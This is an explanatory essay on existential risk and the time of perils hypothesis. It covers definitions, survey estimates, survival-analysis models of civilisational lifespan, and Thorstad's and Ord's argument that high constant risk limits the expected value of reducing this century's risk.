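# The time of perils hypothesis and the expected value of reducing existential risk

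## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Existential risk is the risk that humanity will die out early or permanently lose its chance of a worthwhile future. It became a distinct academic subject in the early 2000s, mostly among philosophers, and many people who work on it think that reducing it does more good than almost anything else a person or government could do. Their main reason is the length of the future that a catastrophe would cut off. But that length depends on the dangers humanity will face after the present ones, and writers on the subject disagree about those later dangers.

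Later dangers matter because they affect how much is gained by surviving the present one. For example, one patient faces a single operation with a one-in-five chance of death, followed by forty years of life if the patient survives. Another faces the same chance of death every week, indefinitely. Surviving the operation gains the first patient decades, but surviving one week gains the second little, because the chance of living through ten such weeks is about 11%, and the chance of living through a year of them is less than one in 100,000. The question is which patient humanity resembles, and measuring today's danger alone cannot answer it, because that danger is the same for both.

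Expected value is the usual tool for comparing such prospects. It is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For the patient awaiting the operation, the expected value is 0.8 × 40 = 32 years of life, an average over patients who die and those who survive. A better surgeon who cuts the risk of death from 20% to 18% raises it to 0.82 × 40 = 32.8 years, a gain of nearly ten months. The patient in weekly danger who survives this week can expect about five weeks of life in all, including this one. The same cut in risk, for this week only, is therefore worth 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 weeks, or about 17 hours.

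### What counts as an existential catastrophe

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), gives the definition that most later writers start from. It defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to bring about the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". An existential catastrophe is an event that does either of these things.

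Some of this wording addresses problems that Hilary Greaves discusses in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). Extinction counts only if it is premature, because the universe will not support life forever, and it would be no catastrophe for humanity to end after lasting as long as physics allows. Bostrom's 2002 definition in *Existential Risks* lacked this qualification. "Earth-originating intelligent life" replaces *Homo sapiens* because our descendants might evolve, or alter themselves, into another species and still carry on whatever makes human survival matter. Greaves would add that such life must be sentient as well as intelligent.

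The other half of the definition covers catastrophes that leave people alive. In what Bostrom calls permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which he defines as economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. Humanity might also reach maturity in a bad form that can't be remedied, or reach it in a good form and ruin its prospects later. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) gives a simpler list: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia.

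These wider cases are hard to identify with certainty because nobody can observe that a condition is permanent. Greaves points out that people living just after a worldwide totalitarian takeover could not be certain that an existential catastrophe had happened, because the regime might be short-lived. Extinction does not raise this doubt, and most models of the value of reducing existential risk count only extinction.

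### Parfit's two wars and the astronomical value thesis

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked his readers to compare peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of the world's people and one that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit held that the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the second would kill about fifty million more people at the 1984 population and also prevent all the civilisation that might have followed. Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years.

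Bostrom calculated the expected value of a small reduction in existential risk. If a billion people can live on Earth at any one time, for a billion years, and a life lasts about a century, there could be 10<sup>16</sup> lives. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point (a probability of 10<sup>-8</sup>) then has an expected value of 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>-8</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup>, or a hundred million lives. Bostrom considers this estimate conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers.

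Some of Parfit's followers concluded from sums like this one that the best available ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomical expected value. The philosopher David Thorstad calls this claim the astronomical value thesis in *High risk, low reward*. The thesis sets no exact threshold for "astronomical", but its defenders often take it to mean that reducing existential risk is worth far more than work on poverty, inequality or global health.

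Parfit's comparison does not by itself establish the thesis. He compared outcomes, and wrote only that human history so far *may* be a tiny fraction of the whole. Bostrom's sum multiplies the entire future by the fall in risk, which is correct if the fall is in the total risk over all time. But an action that makes only the present century safer secures those 10<sup>16</sup> lives only if humanity also survives the ten million centuries that follow, so the sum also needs to include the probability that it does. A probability near one would change the result little, but a tiny one would remove most of the hundred million lives, leaving some value from the shorter futures that humanity might still enjoy. Bostrom is optimistic because he thinks that a humanity which reaches technological maturity in good order has a good chance of realising the rest of its potential. But that is a claim about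 later risk, and it needs evidence separate from the evidence that the future could be large.

### How high the risk is now

Nobody can work out the rate of human extinction by counting past cases. Humanity has survived natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, so they are unlikely to end it in the next hundred. But Bostrom argues that most of the present risk comes from human activity, and above all from technologies that have no such track record. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) compared the methods researchers use to quantify existential risk and found no single best one. The published figures are judgements, each made at a particular date about a particular event.

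Ord's estimate of existential risk is probably the best known. In 2020 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe over roughly the next hundred years at one in six, counting extinction and the other kinds of catastrophe in his definition. Thorstad reports that the astronomer Martin Rees gave a 50% chance in 2003 that civilisation would collapse by 2100. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because a collapsed civilisation might recover.

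Surveys draw on more people but do not remove this difficulty. The table gives the median answer for each group, meaning that half of its respondents gave a lower figure and half a higher one.

| Who answered, and when | Event | Period | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk, 2008 | Human extinction | To 2100 | 19% |
| Domain experts, Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Human extinction | To 2100 | 6% |
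| Superforecasters, same tournament | Human extinction | To 2100 | 1% |
| Domain experts, same tournament | Death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years | To 2100 | 20% |
| Superforecasters, same tournament | Death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years | To 2100 | 9% |
| Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), December 2024 | Extinction, or similarly grave and lasting loss of human power, caused by AI | No closing year | 10% |
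| Attendees of a summit on existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent human disempowerment | To 2100 | 25% |
| AI experts, May–June 2026, on the assumption of rapid AI progress by 2030 | Death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, from any cause | To 2100 | 15% |

The Oxford figure came from an informal poll, and Bostrom warns that its respondents may not represent experts at large. The tournament was more careful. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought together specialists in the various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range prediction, to forecast and argue over several months. The two groups still gave very different estimates of the risk of extinction at the end. Their later record does not settle which group deserves more trust. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term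 Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that they did about equally well on the 38 shorter-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Skill at forecasting over three years may also be a poor guide to skill over eighty.

The most recently published survey is the fourth by the research group AI Impacts, which came out in September 2026 but used answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a mean answer of 18.3% and a median of 10%. The mean is much higher because a minority of high answers pulls it up. About one in ten of the invited researchers replied. The question, as Portfolio words it, has no end date, so the answers cannot be read as a risk per century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) has more recent answers that do have an end date, but they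 concern a disaster that most of humanity could survive. The summit's 25% comes from 59 people, most of whom chose this field because they already thought the danger was serious, as the *Survey of AI safety leaders* acknowledges. One of them put the chance of extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

Estimates vary greatly with the event being estimated, even within one group. The tournament's experts thought a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity was more than three times as likely as extinction. Thorstad assumes a 20% existential risk for this century in order to have a definite number, and calls the view that the risk is about that high "existential risk pessimism". The 20% figure is close to Ord's estimate for existential catastrophe in the broad sense. If it is read as the risk of extinction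 alone, it matches the Oxford poll but is more than three times the tournament experts' median and twenty times the superforecasters'.

The figures also go out of date. In a talk almost four years after his book came out, Ord said he thought nuclear risk had risen since he wrote it, partly because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He thought existential risk from climate change had fallen, for two reasons. Countries were on course to emit less carbon than the worst projections assumed, which lowered the risk itself. Climate scientists had also narrowed the range of warming they expected from a given amount of carbon, which meant the risk had always been smaller than it seemed.

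We can't infer the next century's risk from any of these numbers. If every later century carries the same one-in-six risk that Ord estimates for this one, humanity has about a 16% chance of surviving ten centuries, including this one. If the risk drops after this century to one in 10,000 per century, the chance is about 83%. Ord's estimate is equally consistent with both scenarios, and also with one in which risk keeps rising. None of the questions in the table isolates the risk in any later century. The British government's Stern Review of the economics of climate change (2006) did use an extinction probability that could be applied year after year, 0.1% annually, which Bostrom converts to 9.5% over a hundred years. But the rate was needed to discount future benefits, and adopting a constant rate for that purpose is no evidence that the risk will stay constant.

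### What the models take for granted

Turning probabilities of survival into a value also requires moral assumptions, and the models share three. The first is that actions should be ranked by expected value, so a small chance of securing an enormous future can outweigh a certain but modest benefit. This is standard decision theory, though Bostrom concedes that extremely small chances and infinite values raise unresolved problems.

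The models also give future lives full weight. A life a million years from now matters as much as an equally good life today, even though the person will exist only if humanity survives. Totalism, the view that the goodness of a world is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it, leads naturally to this position. "Person-affecting" views hold, roughly, that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and a person who never exists is not deprived of anything. Greaves notes that the implications of these views for extinction are less clear.

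Finally, the models assume that the future is good on balance, so that more of it is better. Philosophers who give preventing suffering very strong priority over creating happiness have reason to doubt this. So do those who think humans harm other animals so badly that an early end to humanity would be a net gain.

Thorstad criticizes the astronomical value thesis, but he grants all three assumptions because he wants an argument that the thesis's defenders cannot dismiss by rejecting a moral premise. He also thinks that successful objections to these assumptions would only lower the value of reducing existential risk further. He and the defenders therefore disagree mainly about a factual question, which is how dangerous later centuries will be. Carl Sagan, Parfit and Ord have each described the present as an unusually dangerous era that humanity might outlive. The time of perils hypothesis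 is the claim that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives a limited period.

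## Modelling how long a civilisation lasts

The time of perils hypothesis is about how existential risk changes from one century to the next. To judge how much these changes matter, we need to use the risk in each century to calculate a civilisation's chance of survival. The method comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things such as people and machines last.

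### From risk per century to the chance of survival

Let r<sub>1</sub> be the probability of existential catastrophe in this century, r<sub>2</sub> the probability of catastrophe in the next century if humanity survives this one, and so on. These are hazard rates, meaning the chance that something ends in a given period if it has lasted until the period begins. Demographers call this the force of mortality (*Is there a cap on longevity?*, 2021, a review of the statistics of very long human lives). The hazard rate for a century can be much higher than the chance, as seen from today, that humanity will end in that century. With a 20% risk in every century, the chance that humanity will end in the tenth is only about 2.7%, because it will probably have ended before then.

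To survive n centuries, humanity must survive each of them in turn, so the chance is a product:

S<sub>n</sub> = (1 − r<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − r<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − r<sub>n</sub>)

If humanity faces a constant 20% risk each century, like the patient in weekly danger, it has an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries and about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving fifty. The expected number of full centuries it survives is the sum of its chances of surviving at least one century, at least two, at least three and so on, because each completed century adds one to the total. For a 20% risk, the sum is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 4. For any constant risk r, it is (1 − r)/r, which gives 999 centuries when the risk is 0.1%.

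A constant hazard rate also has no memory. A civilisation that has already come through fifty centuries at 20% can still expect only four more. (This assumes we know the rate. Someone unsure of it should take long survival as a sign that it is low.)

Using a century as the unit is only a convenience. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, works in years and converts a 20% risk per century into about 0.223% per year. This is slightly more than 0.2% because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived the previous years.

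### When humanity could last without end

Under any constant risk above zero, the chance of survival shrinks towards zero over time, and a lower risk only delays this. At 0.1% per century, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving a thousand centuries but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving ten thousand. Humanity has a chance of lasting forever only if the risks of all future centuries add up to a finite sum and no single century's risk is 100%.

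If the risks of catastrophe in all future centuries have a finite sum, humanity has some chance of surviving forever. The chance of a catastrophe in any stretch of centuries is at most the sum of the risks in those centuries. Because the total is finite, there must be a century after which the remaining risks add up to less than a half. Humanity has some chance of reaching that century, and if it does, it has a better than even chance of surviving every century after it.

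A finite sum is also necessary. Since 1 − r is never larger than e<sup>−r</sup>, the chance of surviving n centuries is at most e<sup>−(r<sub>1</sub> + … + r<sub>n</sub>)</sup>. If the sum grows without limit, this upper bound falls to zero, and so does the chance of survival.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, state the same condition for risk that varies continuously. They plot the hazard rate against time and show that survival is possible only if the area under the curve is finite. They call this area "cumulative risk", though it is not a probability and can be greater than one. If the area is one, the chance of survival is e<sup>−1</sup>, or about 37%.

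Even if the risk of extinction per century falls towards zero, the risks over all centuries may not have a finite sum. If the risk in century i is 0.2/i<sup>2</sup> (20%, 5%, 2.2%, 1.25% and so on), the risks add up to about 0.33, and humanity has about a 70% chance of surviving forever. If the risk is instead 0.2/i (20%, 10%, 6.7%, 5% and so on), it still falls towards zero, but the sum grows without limit and extinction is certain.

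| Risk in century i | Chance of surviving 10 centuries | 50 centuries | 1,000 centuries | Forever | Expected full centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 1 in 70,000 | about 1 in 10<sup>97</sup> | 0 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 37% | 0 | 999 |
| 0.2/i | 54% | 39% | 22% | 0 | Infinite |
| 0.2/i<sup>2</sup> | 72% | 70% | 70% | 70% | Infinite |

In the third row, extinction is certain, yet the expected number of centuries is infinite because the chance of survival falls so slowly. It is still about 3.4% after ten million centuries, and the sum of these chances over all centuries grows without limit. Humanity is less likely to reach its thousandth century with this risk than with a constant risk of 0.1%, but if it does, its risk will be far lower and still falling.

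The expected number of centuries is finite if physics limits how long a civilisation can last. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note in *Extinction of the human species* (2025) that the brightening Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for animals within several billion years, although humans may have adapted or left by then. If nothing can last beyond a billion years, or ten million centuries, the 0.2/i series gives about 430,000 expected centuries and the 0.2/i<sup>2</sup> series about seven million.

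Thorstad has suggested that in most models risk must fall exponentially (by the same proportion every century) or faster for humanity to have a chance of lasting forever. The 0.2/i<sup>2</sup> series falls more slowly. By the hundredth century, its risk is falling by only about 2% per century. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, had already given a family of risks that fall more slowly than exponentially and still leave a positive chance of surviving forever. One of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples also uses a hazard rate that falls as a power of time.

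Exponential decline isn't always better for survival, either. In another of Eubanks's examples, the hazard shrinks by 40% each period, so the chance of surviving forever equals the chance of surviving two and a half periods at the initial hazard. If risk starts at 20% in the first century, that chance is about 57%, lower than the 70% for the 0.2/i<sup>2</sup> series. The exponential series has higher risks in the second and third centuries (12.5% and 7.7%, compared with 5% and 2.2%), and its later decline doesn't make up for them.

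The level at which risk settles also matters. Muñoz Morán models a risk that declines exponentially towards a floor. If that floor is constant and above zero, extinction is eventually certain, however fast the risk declines. With a floor of 0.01% per century, humanity can expect to last at most 9,999 full centuries, or about a million years.

But the finite-sum condition is too strict if we only want to know whether humanity could last a very long time. A constant risk of one in a billion per century fails the condition, but would give humanity a 99% chance of lasting a billion years.

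### What the past shows about natural risk

These series are illustrations, and we need evidence to know which, if any, resembles the real one. The best evidence is humanity's long survival of natural hazards. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the length of this record to work out how high the natural extinction rate could be. The record reflects every natural hazard, including those nobody has identified, whereas estimating the risk from asteroids, volcanoes and other known hazards one by one might leave something out.

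Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume a constant yearly extinction rate μ, so the chance of surviving t years is e<sup>−μt</sup>. This assumption fits the fossil record of many groups of species well. Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. At a yearly rate of 1 in 14,000, a species would have only a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long, so the researchers are almost sure that the true rate is lower. At 1 in 87,000 the chance would be one in ten, which gives a tighter but less certain bound. A longer record would lower both bounds.

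| Starting point of the record | Length in years | Yearly rate that gives a one-in-ten chance of the record | Yearly rate that gives a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 (0.12% per century) | 1 in 14,000 (0.7% per century) |
| Early modern human fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 (0.07%) | 1 in 23,000 (0.4%) |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 (0.01%) | 1 in 140,000 (0.07%) |

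Even the loosest of these bounds is about one-thirtieth of the 20% per century in the standard pessimistic models. The bounds don't depend heavily on the assumption of a constant rate. If the rate varied, they apply to its average over the whole record, though they don't rule out a short period of much higher risk.

A more serious worry is that we could not have observed anything except survival. If a species needs a long time to develop science, any species that dates its own fossils will find a long record of survival, whether its ancestors were safe or merely lucky. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested four models of how long a species takes to become such an observer. In the simplest, the transition is a single chance event that is equally likely in every year. In the others, its probability rises over time, it requires several steps, or it takes a fixed time.

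In the simplest model, the bias raises the bounds by less than a factor of two, even if observers are extremely slow to appear on average. This is because, when the extinction rate is high, the few species that survive to become observers must do so unusually early. If species typically last 1,000 years but take a million years on average to become observers, the rare species that succeeds will typically do so after about 1,000 years, and its record will be short. A record of 200,000 years is therefore still good evidence of a low extinction rate.

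The argument fails if observers can't appear early. If the transition takes a fixed time of nearly 200,000 years, every observer sees a record at least that long, so the record is almost no evidence about the extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed time implausible because cultural development involves so much chance. To make humanity's record unsurprising at an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000, the several-step model needs sixteen steps, and observers then have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of appearing within 10,000 years. Archaeological evidence also suggests that the timing could have been quite different. Signs of modern behaviour, such as artwork and advanced tools, appear in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

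Other species provide a check that doesn't depend on our own survival. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* uses a background rate of two extinctions per 10,000 species per century, which implies that a species lasts about 500,000 years on average. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite a similar rate as the highest estimate for mammals, along with others several times lower. The median span of hominin species (humans and their close extinct relatives) is about 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after a correction for missing fossils. All these estimates imply extinction rates below 1 in 87,000 a year, but some imply rates above 1 in 870,000, so other species support the tightest bound less than the looser ones.

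The frequency of large natural disasters supports the same conclusion. Asteroids at least five kilometres across strike about once every six million years, and mass extinctions have occurred about once every thirty million. Supervolcanic eruptions are an apparent exception, occurring every 17,000 years by one estimate, but it is doubtful that most of them threaten extinction. The largest eruption of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and people in South Africa thrived before and after it.

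### Why the record says little about risks that humans create

The bounds cover only dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history, which excludes nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. We could try the same calculation on nuclear weapons, but humanity has lived with them for only about eighty years. Even if the risk of extinction were nearly 3% a year, or about 94% a century, humanity would have a one-in-ten chance of surviving eighty years, so the record is consistent with almost any view of the danger.

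Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think human-made extinction risk is probably greater than natural risk, citing the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk that year was more than four times their loosest bound on the annual natural risk. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, but it shows that human-made risk could exceed natural risk even if a nuclear war were very unlikely to cause extinction.

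Some dangers are partly natural and partly human-made. Modern travel could spread a natural disease that would once have stayed local, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. The record still provides a baseline for these dangers. Anyone who claims that natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must also claim that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times as dangerous as it was, and perhaps 870 times. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report a related warning from the researcher Seth Baum that the old threats may interact with weaknesses of modern civilisation that early humans did not have.

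### Whether a larger population is harder to destroy

Some critics reject the assumption that risk stays constant because they think humanity should become safer as it grows, since ten billion people ought to be harder to kill than a hundred. If the dangers to different groups are independent, the chance that every group dies out falls quickly as the number of groups grows. Suppose humanity consists of separate communities, each with a 50% chance of dying out in a given century. The chance that all of them die out in that century is about 1 in 1,000 for ten communities and about 1 in a million for twenty.

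Eubanks shows that the number of communities doesn't have to grow quickly for a civilisation to have a chance of lasting forever. He imagines someone who stores data on hard drives that each have a 50% chance of failing every year. The owner adds one drive a year and restores any that fail, so the data are lost only if every drive fails in the same year. The data have a 29% chance of lasting forever. Eubanks adds that this depends on the drives failing independently. Any constant chance of an event that destroys them all at once, however small, reduces the chance of lasting forever to zero. Similarly, if our twenty communities also face a 1% chance per century of a disaster that kills everyone, their total risk is just over 1%, and another thousand communities would not bring it below 1%.

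So the strength of the objection depends on the danger. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues agree that a large population, a wide range and a varied diet protect a species from natural extinction. These advantages also give some protection against human-made dangers, since a catastrophe would have to reach people in very different environments. But trade and travel connect most of those people. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe a scenario in which an engineered disease with a long incubation period infects most of humanity before anyone falls ill. A larger population on a connected Earth would not be more independent, though settlements on other worlds might be.

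Growth may even add to the danger if it increases the number of people able to cause a catastrophe. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a civilisation in which each actor has a small, fixed chance every year of using a technology that ends it. If a constant number of actors would give the civilisation an even chance of lasting 600 years, 1% annual growth in their number would reduce that to about 190 years. By then the growing group has had as many opportunities to cause disaster as the constant group would have in 600 years. The model leaves out any improvement in defences, which might offset the growth. But people who put existential risk near 20% per century attribute nearly all of it to human technology, so population growth alone gives them little reason to expect the risk to fall.

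## Why high constant risk lowers the value of reducing it

Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a high level of existential risk can be a reason to do less about it if the risk stays high from century to century, though most people would take it as a reason to do more. He multiplies the chance of surviving each century by the value of that century, adds up the results, and compares the totals with and without an action that makes the present century safer.

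Toby Ord devised the model behind this argument. In an unpublished draft, *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014), he found that under simple assumptions the value of reducing existential risk is "large, but not overwhelming", and asked what further assumptions would make it vast. Adamczewski (2017), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, explained the draft at greater length and added some extensions. (The January 2018 manuscript of this essay carries the name Thomas Sittler.) Ord published a much shorter version of the draft in 2020 as Appendix E of *The Precipice*. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, credited the model to Ord and Adamczewski, and Muñoz Morán also credits Thorstad. Adamczewski has objected that the model is Ord's alone and that he himself only helped to explain it. Thorstad's contribution, in the 2022 working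 paper and then in the 2023 article, was to ask what the model implies for people who think the risk is high.

### The value of the world under constant risk

Thorstad calls Ord's starting point the Simple Model. Every century of human life has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk, r. Every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value follows it. A century adds v if humanity survives to its end, and the chance of surviving to the end of the i-th century is (1 − r)<sup>i</sup>. The value of the world is the sum over all centuries:

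V[W] = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)<sup>2</sup> + v(1 − r)<sup>3</sup> + …

Multiplying this series by (1 − r) gives the same series without its first term. So V[W] − (1 − r)V[W] = v(1 − r). The left side equals rV[W], and dividing both sides by r gives

V[W] = v(1 − r)/r

This is v times the expected number of centuries that humanity survives in full. The world is worth 4v if the risk is 20% per century and 999v if it is 0.1%. The century in which humanity dies out is not counted. Counting it in full would add v to the value of the world whether or not anyone acts to reduce risk, so it would not change the value of acting.

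At a constant 20% risk per century, the distant future adds little to the world's expected value. According to a formula in Sittler's manuscript, half of that value lies in the next 69 centuries if the risk is 1%, and in roughly the next three if it is 20%. Risk has the same effect as a discount rate, even though the model gives a life in the fiftieth century the same weight as a life today. Thorstad suggests that people who doubt the importance of the far future could appeal to this uncertainty about survival, rather than to the more controversial view that later benefits matter less simply because they are later.

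### What one safer century is worth

Suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves all later centuries as dangerous as before. If humanity survives this century, it gains v and then faces the same prospects as it does today, worth v(1 − r)/r. Together these come to v/r. The action raises the chance of getting this from 1 − r to 1 − r + fr, so the action is worth

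fr × v/r = fv

The level of risk cancels out. Halving a 20% risk raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points, and survival is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.5v. Halving a 2% risk raises the chance by only one point, but survival is worth 50v, so the gain is again 0.5v. Removing this century's risk altogether is worth only v, because humanity would be certain to survive the century but would then face the same risks as now.

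Ord explained the result as two effects that cancel out. If the risk is high, there is not much future to save, and if it is low, nobody can reduce it by many percentage points. He added, in a passage Sittler quotes, that "there is no sweet spot between these extremes". But Ord did not conclude that reducing risk was pointless. To halve this century's risk, people might have to give up new technologies or live under much heavier surveillance. He thought an expected gain of half a century of civilisation was in keeping with the difficulty of such a change.

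Cutting a risk from 20% to 10% is probably harder than cutting it from 2% to 1%, so it may seem fairer to compare reductions by the same number of percentage points than by the same fraction. If an action lowers this century's risk from r to r − f, the chance of survival rises by f, and the gain is fv/r. This comparison is even worse for the pessimist, because a cut of a given size is worth less when the risk is higher, with a hundredfold difference between 20% and 0.2%.

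| Risk in every century | Value conditional on survival | Size of a 10% relative cut | Value of a 10% relative cut | Value of a cut of 0.1 percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5v | 2 points | 0.1v | 0.005v |
| 2% | 50v | 0.2 points | 0.1v | 0.05v |
| 0.2% | 500v | 0.02 points | 0.1v | 0.5v |

Absolute reductions in risk are also worth at most the value of one century, v, because they can't exceed the existing risk. If the risk is 0.2%, the largest possible reduction is 0.2 percentage points, which is worth v.

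Relative and absolute cuts in risk are easy to confuse. If later risk is 1% per century, halving a 1% risk this century adds half a century to humanity's expected future. Sittler writes that, with the same later risk, halving this century's risk would add fifty centuries, but that figure is for a cut of 50 percentage points, which is possible only if this century's risk is at least 50%.

The better measure depends on the action. Better safety training in laboratories might prevent a certain share of accidents, however many there would have been, so its effect is best measured as a relative cut. Repairing a known fault in a missile warning system removes a specific danger, so its effect is easier to state in percentage points. A pessimist might reply that high risk leaves more cheap opportunities to reduce it, so the same money buys a larger relative cut. This would restore some of the link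 between higher risk and the greater value of reducing it, but a relative cut can't exceed 100%, so it still can't be worth more than v.

The Simple Model greatly reduces Bostrom's figure of a hundred million lives for a cut of 10<sup>−8</sup> in existential risk. On his assumptions, v is a billion lives. With a constant risk of 20% per century, surviving this century is worth five billion lives, so a cut of 10<sup>−8</sup> in this century's risk saves 50 lives in expectation. With a constant risk of 0.2%, the same cut saves 5,000. The figure would return to a hundred million only if the risk were about one in ten million per century.

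The difference depends on whether the action reduces this century's risk or the total risk. Ord's draft describes a "trivial model", in which the value of the future is humanity's full potential multiplied by the chance of ever fulfilling it. Sittler warns that people who use this model may mistakenly treat this century's risk as the total risk.

### Risk now and risk later

The results for relative and absolute cuts both follow from one identity, which Thorstad credits to the mathematician David Holmes. If an action reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, its value is

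V[W] × fr/(1 − r)

Here r is the risk in this century, and 1 − r is the chance of surviving it. Dividing V[W] by 1 − r gives the value conditional on survival. Multiplying that by fr, the reduction in percentage points, gives the value of the action. The earlier calculation for the patient in weekly danger, 0.02 × 5 weeks, is an example.

The identity holds for any pattern of later risk, even if value also varies from century to century, provided that the action changes only this century's risk and that nothing of value follows extinction. This makes it possible to separate two opinions that the Simple Model combines, one about how dangerous this century is and one about how dangerous later centuries will be.

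Sittler's manuscript separates present from later risk by giving this century a risk r<sub>1</sub> and every later century a risk r. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of its future is v/r, which depends on later risk but not on r<sub>1</sub>. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is therefore worth fr<sub>1</sub>v/r. The table shows the value of a 10% relative cut for different combinations of present and later risk.

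| Risk this century | Later risk of 20% per century | Later risk of 0.2% per century |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1v | 10v |
| 0.2% | 0.001v | 0.1v |

If later risk is held fixed, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth 100 times as much when that risk is 20% as when it is 0.2%, because the cut removes 100 times as many percentage points. This matches common sense. But if this century's risk is held fixed, the same cut is worth only a hundredth as much when later risk is 20% as when it is 0.2%, because there is less future to save. The Simple Model assumes that present and later risk are equal, so the two effects cancel out and the cut is worth 0.1v at either level of risk.

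The value of an absolute cut does not depend on this century's risk, so nothing offsets the effect of higher risk in later centuries. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.5v if later risk is 0.2% per century, but 0.005v if it is 20%. The hundredfold reduction that Thorstad finds in the value of an absolute cut under pessimism therefore comes entirely from pessimism about later centuries.

Harris, in *Summary*, a short account of Thorstad's paper for the Global Priorities Institute, reports the paper as concluding that the case for reducing existential risk is strongest when the risk is low. This is right for absolute cuts if "the risk" means the risk in every century. If it means only this century's risk, a low figure makes a relative cut less valuable. The same distinction matters for critics who think researchers have exaggerated existential risk. Critics who believe the risk is 0.2%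 in every century should value an absolute cut more than pessimists do. Those who believe that researchers have exaggerated only the present danger, and that later risk will be low in any case, have good reason to value a relative cut less.

### Whether anyone believes in constant high risk

Few people who estimate existential risk at around 20% this century expect it to stay at that level forever. The essay *The discount rate is not zero* reports that Ord, for example, thinks the risk must vary over time. So one could object that the Simple Model refutes a view that hardly anyone holds.

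A reader raised this objection when Thorstad presented his argument online. Thorstad had defined existential risk pessimism as the view that risk *per century* is very high, and the reader doubted that the people he cited believed this. Thorstad agreed that many pessimists expect risk to fall, and admitted that his terminology was somewhat misleading. He had tried defining pessimism as a view about this century only, but then had to mention the assumption of constant risk so often that the text became clumsy. Readers complained about both definitions. The working paper and the article define pessimism as a view about this century and state the assumption of constant risk separately.

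The objection is right about what people believe, and Thorstad accepts it. He says his paper can be read as an argument that pessimists should probably believe in a time of perils. But the argument still matters to people who already expect risk to fall, because it means that their case for the enormous value of reducing risk depends on that expectation. Someone who puts this century's risk at 20% can't say what cutting it by one percentage point is worth without a view about the risk in later centuries. The cut is worth a twentieth of a century if later risk is also 20% per century, and a thousand centuries if later risk is one in 100,000 per century.

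The cap of one century also assumes that the reduction affects only the present century and that later centuries are no more valuable than this one. Relaxing either assumption can raise the value of the reduction. If both hold, the cap applies at every level of constant risk, including very low ones.

### How much value is left

Even with a cap of one century's value, reducing risk can be worth a great deal. If about eight billion people are alive at any time, v is 800 billion years of human life. At a constant 20% risk, a cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.005v, or four billion years of life. This equals half a year for everyone alive, or fifty million lives of eighty years. Only a fifth of this value falls in the present century, which provides v of the 5v that survival is worth.

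Very small reductions in risk have little value in the Simple Model. Thorstad considers an action that reduces this century's risk by a trillionth of its level. By the same arithmetic, this is worth about ten months of one person's life, and he suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good. In this model, the size and cost of a reduction matter as much as they do for any other good cause.

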